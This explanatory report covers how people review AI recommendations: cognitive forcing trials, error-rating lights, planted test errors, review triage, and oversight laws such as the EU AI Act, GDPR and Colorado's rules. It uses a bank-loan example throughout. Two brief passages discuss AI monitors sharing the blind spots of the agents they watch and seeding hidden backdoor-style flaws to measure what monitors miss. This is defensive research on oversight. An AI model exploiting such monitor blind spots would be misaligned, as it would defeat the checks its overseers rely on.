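Two-sided explanations without a debate have had weaker results. Bansal and colleagues had already tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of one, and found no clear gain in accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 people checked factual claims. When a model explained only its own verdict, people relied too much on its wrong verdicts. They did so less when it argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, but they were not significantly more accurate than people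 who just used a search engine.

The main danger of showing both sides is false balance. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs for a good option and a terrible one, so a reviewer may conclude that the question is open. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time, and reviewers who read both arguments choose correctly 84 percent of the time. They would make 11 fewer correct decisions per 100 than if they had accepted the AI's choice every time. Showing both sides suits cases in which the AI is unsure or competent people disagree, but not clear cases, such as when an officer needs to know that an applicant's identity documents are forged.

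The four choices at Greenfields were the kind for which Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option. Their own agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and no group in the trial had an agent that did. Turner recommends adding a standing instruction to the agent's settings file that tells it to make such choices explicit and explain why an analyst might choose differently. An analyst could do this today, but there is no evidence yet on how much it would reduce the 86 percent.

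When the choices lead to a number, the agent could calculate the result for every combination of options instead of arguing for the ones it prefers. It could run all 16 analyses of the farm programme in the time an analyst takes to read one paragraph about crop yields. If the benefit clears the board's threshold in 13 of them, the four choices matter little, and the analyst can follow the agent's preferences without much worry. But if it clears the threshold only when the analysis measures yield per hectare, the board has to decide whether it cares about land or money, which the analyst can't settle with statistical skill.

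## What gets reviewers to think before they approve?

The best evidence for and against a loan is no help if the officer clicks "lend" without reading it. Cognitive forcing is the term for designs that make a reviewer think before accepting an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors have used checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and a rule that they must explicitly rule out an alternative. On a screen with AI advice, it usually takes one of three forms:

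- Judging first means that the reviewer records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and may change the decision.
- Waiting means that the AI's answer appears only after a delay, which gives the reviewer time to form a view.
- Asking means that the AI's answer stays hidden until the reviewer clicks to see it.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's opinion follows the same reasoning as the rule that forensic examiners describe a smudged print before looking at the suspect's. The difference is that the screen withholds an opinion rather than a fact about the case.

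### Meals and a faulty adviser

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all three forms with ordinary AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions, each time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

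| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent when they saw the advice at once. With forcing, people ignored more bad advice but also a little more good advice. That tradeoff doesn't suit everyone, but it suits a lender who loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

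The three forms didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple button.

Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, but their average ratings for liking and trust were not clearly lower. The people who liked and trusted their design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a bank that lets its officers vote on which screen to adopt may choose the one that produces the most overreliance.

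The researchers also measured how much each participant enjoys effortful thinking, and report that those who enjoy it benefited more. The difference was clearest in the share of answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this share from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. So forcing seems to help even people who would rather not think hard, at least with identifying the ingredient, the easier half of the task.

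### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging first under harder conditions, with an AI that became less accurate during the study. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help, and told them that it had been 96 percent accurate in testing. The researchers had actually set its recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw each recommendation before hearing the sound, while the other half judged the sound first and could then revise their answer.

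The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 percent of the time. With 24 people in each group, the gap of 12.5 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 27. Judging first therefore probably had little or no benefit in that block, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker.

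Few of the 48 physicians realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six mentioned it afterwards, and only 18 reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed.

In the group that judged first, the physicians' first judgements show how well they could do without the AI. These judgements were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and from the second block onward they were more accurate than the final answers, so the physicians often gave up a right answer.

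The trial differed from clinical practice in several ways. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient in front of them, and a real system would rarely go from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, which makes that block's results harder to interpret.

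### What a disagreement tells the reviewer

Judging first gives reviewers one thing they would not otherwise have, which is the knowledge that the AI disagrees with them. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement proves that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. If the reviewer alone is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer is right in this share of disagreements:

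*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The table applies this to an invented physician who is right 75 percent of the time alone.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements in which the physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 27 | 11% |
| 90% | 30 | 25% |
| 60% | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 75% |
| 0% | 75 | 100% |

The 96 percent figure was out of date. A physician who believed it would have good reason to defer to the AI, because if it were correct, the AI would be right in 24 of the 27 disagreements. But by the last block, a physician who always deferred would have replaced every right answer with a wrong one.

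Because the AI was always wrong on a yes-or-no question, physicians who judged first saw it contradict their right answers and confirm their wrong ones. That may be why they did worse than the group that had not committed to an answer first. Their confidence in their first judgements fell even though the accuracy of those judgements did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

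A first judgement therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell right from wrong unaided and has some reason to stand by that judgement when the AI disagrees. If the reviewer is guessing, the formula reduces to the AI's error rate, so the guess adds nothing. In the meal experiment, someone who disagreed with the AI could look at the photograph again and see the food the AI had missed. Listening again to a faint murmur does much less to settle a disagreement. A loan officer who has found the hotel email can go back to it, but one who just feels that 4 percent is too low has much less to go back to.

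Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

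Reviewers who see only AI proposals may gradually lose the skill of making decisions themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, to maintain their skills and keep them engaged.

First judgements can also help reveal a failing AI, even if reviewers abandon them after seeing its answer. As the AI in the table gets worse, disagreements rise from 27 per 100 cases to 50 and then 75. One physician with ten cases could easily put this down to bad luck, but a hospital that records thousands of first judgements would notice it quickly. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system, and counting disagreements would take little effort.

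### A traffic light from three other models

Cognitive forcing requires the same effort on every case, whether or not anything is wrong. The alternative is to tell reviewers where effort is most likely to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each worked through six written patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of these recommendations.

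The design combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard benchmark with a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scorers didn't know which group a physician was in.

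Training alone was not enough in an earlier trial with a similar design. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that among 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received flawed advice still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

The 7.6 points measure the quality of reasoning, not the share of errors caught, and the true gain could be quite small. Because the physicians got the reminder and the light together, the trial can't show which helped. But the light gave new evidence about each case, while the reminder was the same every time.

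Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so most warnings were probably right. Errors are much rarer in ordinary work. Suppose a light flags 80 percent of flawed recommendations and 10 percent of sound ones. If half of the recommendations are flawed, 89 percent of its warnings are right. If 2 percent are flawed, only 14 percent of its warnings are right, and reviewers may start to ignore the light. The rating models could also make the same mistake as the model they rate, and the light would then turn green on a flawed recommendation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how AI developers pass work and its review to AI agents, warns that AI monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

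### Fake weapons in real luggage

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Fatigue lowers catch rates further over a long session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making searchers wait before they can answer.

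Airports deal with the problem by seeding errors. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these images, and the screeners must pass a test before they resume work.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched crowded displays for a rare T or O among similar letters. They found 68.0 percent of the real targets when there were no planted ones, and 75.6 percent when the researchers added displays with planted targets. False alarms did not increase.

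The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, all the planted targets were the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often and didn't examine more of each display, which may explain the result. Planting absurd incomes in a bank's loan files may therefore train officers to look mainly at incomes.

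Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 test images were. The images came from a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of such images. The raters judged 34 percent to be unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can score well without finding real weapons. Still, screeners who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners.

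Two proposals from late 2026 would make wider use of seeded errors in AI review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests that a company plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all its AI agents' work and measure the share that both its AI monitors and its staff miss. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) would add a threshold at which the machine must defer. Both proposals are mainly about measurement, and neither offers evidence yet that planted errors keep the reviewers of AI agents alert.

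### What planted errors cost

Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every three to five real ones. At that rate, a loan officer with thirty files a week would get six to ten extra fake ones. In two of the experiments, people also took about 6 to 8 percent longer to decide that a display contained no target. This is practical at an airport because the tests use bags that the screener has to inspect anyway, and each takes seconds, but a fake loan file could take an hour.

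Distrust is harder to avoid, because it seems to be part of how the method works. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that planted targets help by making targets seem more common than they are. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 real proposals, and the bank adds 100 planted errors. The officer now sees 110 errors in 1,100 proposals, so an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time appears to be wrong 10 percent of the time. That could lead the officer to turn down sound loans. The students' false alarms didn't rise, but a bad loan is harder to recognize than a T, even when someone looks right at it. The bank could tell its officers the true error rate, though this might undo some of the benefit.

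A bank would also need a reliable way to stop a planted loan before any money was paid out. Reid and colleagues suggest a test that avoids this risk by using finished work. The organisation picks a task its agents have completed and asks a reviewer to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have stepped in. This test also takes time, but it doesn't involve deceiving anyone.

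### Fewer and weightier cases

Organisations can also give each reviewer fewer cases. A limit by itself only creates a queue, so the organisation has to hire more reviewers or let some proposals through without review. Organisations usually decide which proposals to review by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo.

Suppose a bank's AI makes 1,000 proposals a week, 20 of them wrong. An officer can skim them all and catch 15 percent of the errors, or read 200 carefully and catch 80 percent of the errors in them.

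| What the officer does | Wrong proposals the officer sees | Wrong proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 1,000 | 20 | 3 |
| Reads 200 chosen by good sorting | 15 | 12 |
| Reads 200 chosen at random | 4 | 3.2 |
| Reads 200 chosen by bad sorting | 1 | 0.8 |

Good sorting catches four times as many errors as skimming. It also raises the share of wrong proposals in the officer's pile from 2 percent to 7.5 percent. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect without planted errors, which would raise the catch rate further.

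The right number of actions to send for review depends on how harmful mistakes are. Turan simulated a reviewer who tires, and counted missing the worst kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio favours sending everything for review. He acknowledges that a lower one would favour sending less.

When the sorting is wrong, nobody looks at the errors it puts in the unread pile. The bakery's loan could easily end up there if the bank sorts by confidence and loan size, because the model's confidence is high and $80,000 is a small sum for a bank. The hotel email would then stay unread, however alert the officers are.

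The bank also has to decide whose losses count. Declining a good borrower costs the bank $10,000 in lost profit, so a rule based on the bank's losses would send few refusals for review. But the same refusal might end the borrower's business. An appeal could reverse it, but Cigna's estimate that 5 percent of patients would appeal suggests that few borrowers may try.

To find out whether the sorting works, the bank could have an officer read 20 random proposals a week from the 800 that nobody reviews. The sample would contain a wrong proposal about once every eight weeks with the good sorting in the table, and about once every two weeks with the bad sorting. The bank would need several months to tell which sorting it had, and longer if the officer missed some of the errors.

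### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Even a manageable number of cases can be dull enough that reviewers stop thinking about them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, so they could skip most of the 2,493 interactions.

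The tutors found the workload manageable, but they described the work as repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once in response to that feedback.

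The tutors liked the filter best because it let them avoid reading the same kind of conversation repeatedly. They also liked sharing, which gave them a sense of working together. They suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all. This would save time, but a reviewer who reads one conversation for the whole group would miss an error in another.

These are improvements in how the work felt. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and they could catch fewer if they use the filter to pick interesting conversations over risky ones. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so its results are best read as a detailed account of one workplace.

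The tutors still couldn't see what their feedback achieved, because the assistant changed only once. To fix this, the course's organisers would have had to act on the feedback more often. A better display would not have helped, because it would have had almost no changes to show.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One noticed treating the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but that somebody with authority has to choose the standard. The bakery's bank has the same problem if it has never decided how much of a borrower's income may depend on one customer. Two officers could read the hotel email carefully and reach opposite decisions, and no change to the screen would settle which was right.

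## What do laws require of a human reviewer?

Lawmakers mostly let banks decide how much a borrower may depend on one customer, but they increasingly regulate what the officer applying that policy must be able to see and do. Most of these laws protect individuals rather than companies, so suppose the bakery's owner applies for the $80,000 in their own name.

| Law | What the reviewer must be able to see | Time | Power to reject |
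|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output | No figure | Can disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22, as EU regulators read it | All the relevant data | No figure | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as the UK regulator reads it | The data and factors behind a recommendation | No figure | Training to disagree and power to overturn |
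| Colorado's SB 26-189 and its rules | The primary evidence, plus the output's purpose, limits, main factors and types of input | "Time reasonably necessary" | Authority to approve, modify or override |

### Article 14 and automation bias

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores individual borrowers. A system can still be high-risk if a human reviews its decisions. In one European Commission example, software tests whether pilots may fly long-haul routes. The Commission finds that no exemption applies, partly because the software materially influences the outcome.

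Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to notice malfunctions and to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines broadly enough to include overreliance.

Knowing that AI can be wrong does little to protect reviewers from its errors. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when its advice was flawed. A bank could put "AI can make mistakes" at the top of the short screen and change very little. The duty to let the officer disregard the output is more demanding. The short screen has a "decline" button, but its three facts all support lending, so an officer who wanted to disagree would have no grounds for doing so.

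Article 14 mainly governs how a system is designed, so a system can comply even if nobody ever overrides it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

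### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

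Under the EU data protection regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), organisations can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court went further in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a bank's officers nearly always follow the 4 percent estimate, the estimate may therefore legally count as the decision.

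Britain has loosened this rule. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a bank can't avoid these safeguards by having a loan officer approve decisions without reviewing them.

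The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from hiring. A manager sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

The screen showed everything the manager needed, and the manager had the power to disagree. A decision's legal status as automated can therefore depend on how one person treated one candidate, so two candidates in the same process can have different rights. The colours probably contributed by showing the manager where to save time. An employer could hide them until the manager has read the answers.

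### A score that someone has seen

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties on a company when an automated system "materially influences" a decision in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and insurance. To meet that standard, the system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. This is hard to prove because a manager can always claim to have ignored the output.

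The state attorney general therefore adopted rules in November 2026 that presume influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the presumption applies when a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, the company can show that:

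- the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology);
- that person had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- that person had the authority to conduct their own review, and enough knowledge of the subject;
- the company made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

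Under Rule 6.3, the presumption applies when a hiring manager sees candidates' AI scores, even if the manager also reads work samples and interviews every candidate. The company can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but it cannot do so if its manager simply picks whoever the system ranked first and considers no other information.

Employers could misuse the last item on the list by encouraging managers to overrule the tool now and then to build up a record. The resulting overrides would be like those of the careless reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random.

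Business groups had objected to an October draft, which presumed influence only when the decision matched the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently, and so "penalizes accuracy". The adopted wording still applies to that reviewer, but the company can rebut the presumption with a record of the review. The main burden is therefore keeping records, and it is considerable because a good model and a good reviewer will agree most of the time.

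The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, but doesn't make the decision unlawful. If the law covers it, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can then ask for a human review, which the company must finish within 45 days. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. On a strict reading, an officer who reconsiders a refused loan would have to read all 46 pages without an AI summary.

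Colorado requires a company to provide human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the rules set out when the company can decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Staney adds that the rules were not yet final in early December and a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it decides a challenge by the AI company xAI.

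California's rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A tool reviewed by the same loan officer could therefore fall outside California's rules but remain under Colorado's until the bank produces its evidence.

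### The summary that the law leaves alone

Colorado's law exempts a tool used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. It also exempts the same uses of a larger system if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the decision.

If the bank removed the 4 percent estimate and the word "recommended" but still let the software choose the three facts, it could argue that the software only presents information. That argument might fail, because picking three facts out of 46 pages arguably ranks them, and the law lists "constraining" a decision as a form of influence. Still, a law that focuses on scores gives companies a reason to steer reviewers with summaries instead.

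*When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, a commentary on AI in HR, argues that a summary can influence a manager more than a score can because the summary feels less like a decision tool.

The right to a second review also doesn't cover bad approvals. The law grants it after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or much worse terms. An owner who gets the $80,000 they asked for hasn't had an adverse outcome, even if they later can't repay it.

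### Where a good filter and a legal duty conflict

Colorado requires that anyone reconsidering a refusal have access to the principal factors behind the output. People who estimated apartment prices corrected fewer of a model's mistakes when the screen also showed similar information, namely how the model weighed each feature. The word "access" lets designers put the factors behind a link. But the reviewer must *consider* the primary evidence, so a folder marked "Correspondence (14)" would not be enough if nobody opened it. A log of which folders the officer opened could help or hurt the bank's case.

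Lists of options create a sharper conflict between accuracy and the law. People who labelled distorted photographs were more accurate when they could choose only from the AI's list. But a hospital that restricted doctors to such a list for diagnosis would have trouble complying with Article 14, which requires that they be able to disregard the AI's output in any particular case. Adding an "Other" button would solve the legal problem but might reduce accuracy somewhat. That may well be worth accepting for the sake of patients whose diagnosis isn't on the list.

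Rejecting the AI's output also has to be practical. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company tables. When people who flagged an error also had to type the correct value, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bank that asks for a written reason only when the officer overrides the model likewise makes overriding more work than approving. It could ask for an equally short reason for approvals, or let the officer mark the relevant page with one click.

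Reviewers also need enough time. An officer who spends a full 40-hour week reviewing 30 files has 80 minutes for each. That may be enough for most files, but if a careful review takes two hours, the officer can handle only 20 a week. A bank that assigns 30 would then struggle to show that its officer had the time reasonably necessary, however well the screen is designed.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

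*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Green argues that they rest on a false assumption, because the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also thinks that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can point out that a person makes the final decision, and so adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject.

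Similarly, if someone complains that the model used by the bakery's bank ignores correspondence, the bank could reply that an officer reviews every loan, although the officer doesn't see the correspondence either.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

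Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several others, including treating the affected person with dignity, slowing down a process and having someone who can answer for the result. An applicant with a temporary hardship may reasonably want a person to hear about it, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. But these other reasons don't support an organisation's claim that its reviewers catch errors. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role the person should fill.

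Newer laws also answer part of Green's objection, because they no longer accept a reviewer's mere presence. Colorado's rules cover time, authority and other information, and the ICO looks at what the manager did. However, a manager could satisfy every item on Colorado's list and still miss most bad recommendations, because the list describes the conditions for a good review and not its results. The share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer catches would be closer to the evidence Green wants, but none of the four laws in the table explicitly requires measuring it.

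Green's proposal was designed for public agencies, and a private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. Officials could also approve the justification without scrutinizing it, but they would at least have plenty of time to judge one system, rather than having to judge one loan among thirty.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they often had little control over what happened. Elish compares the way they protect the system and its makers to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

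One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The panel had misled the operators, but early accounts emphasised their errors. A green tick based on an agent's own report can mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

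Some evidence suggests that people assign blame this way to lenders too. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* reports four experiments by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues with 1,801 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a human decision maker's responsibility about 10 points higher when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. A court might divide responsibility differently than these participants did.

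The reviewer may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Elish's argument is compatible with blaming the driver, but it is a reason to also hold responsible whoever designed the job and could have predicted that people would do it badly.

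Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years. A record that contains only the loan officer's name and click makes the officer look responsible for everything in the file. If the bank also saves the screen the officer saw, anyone investigating the bakery's loan can see that the hotel email wasn't on it.
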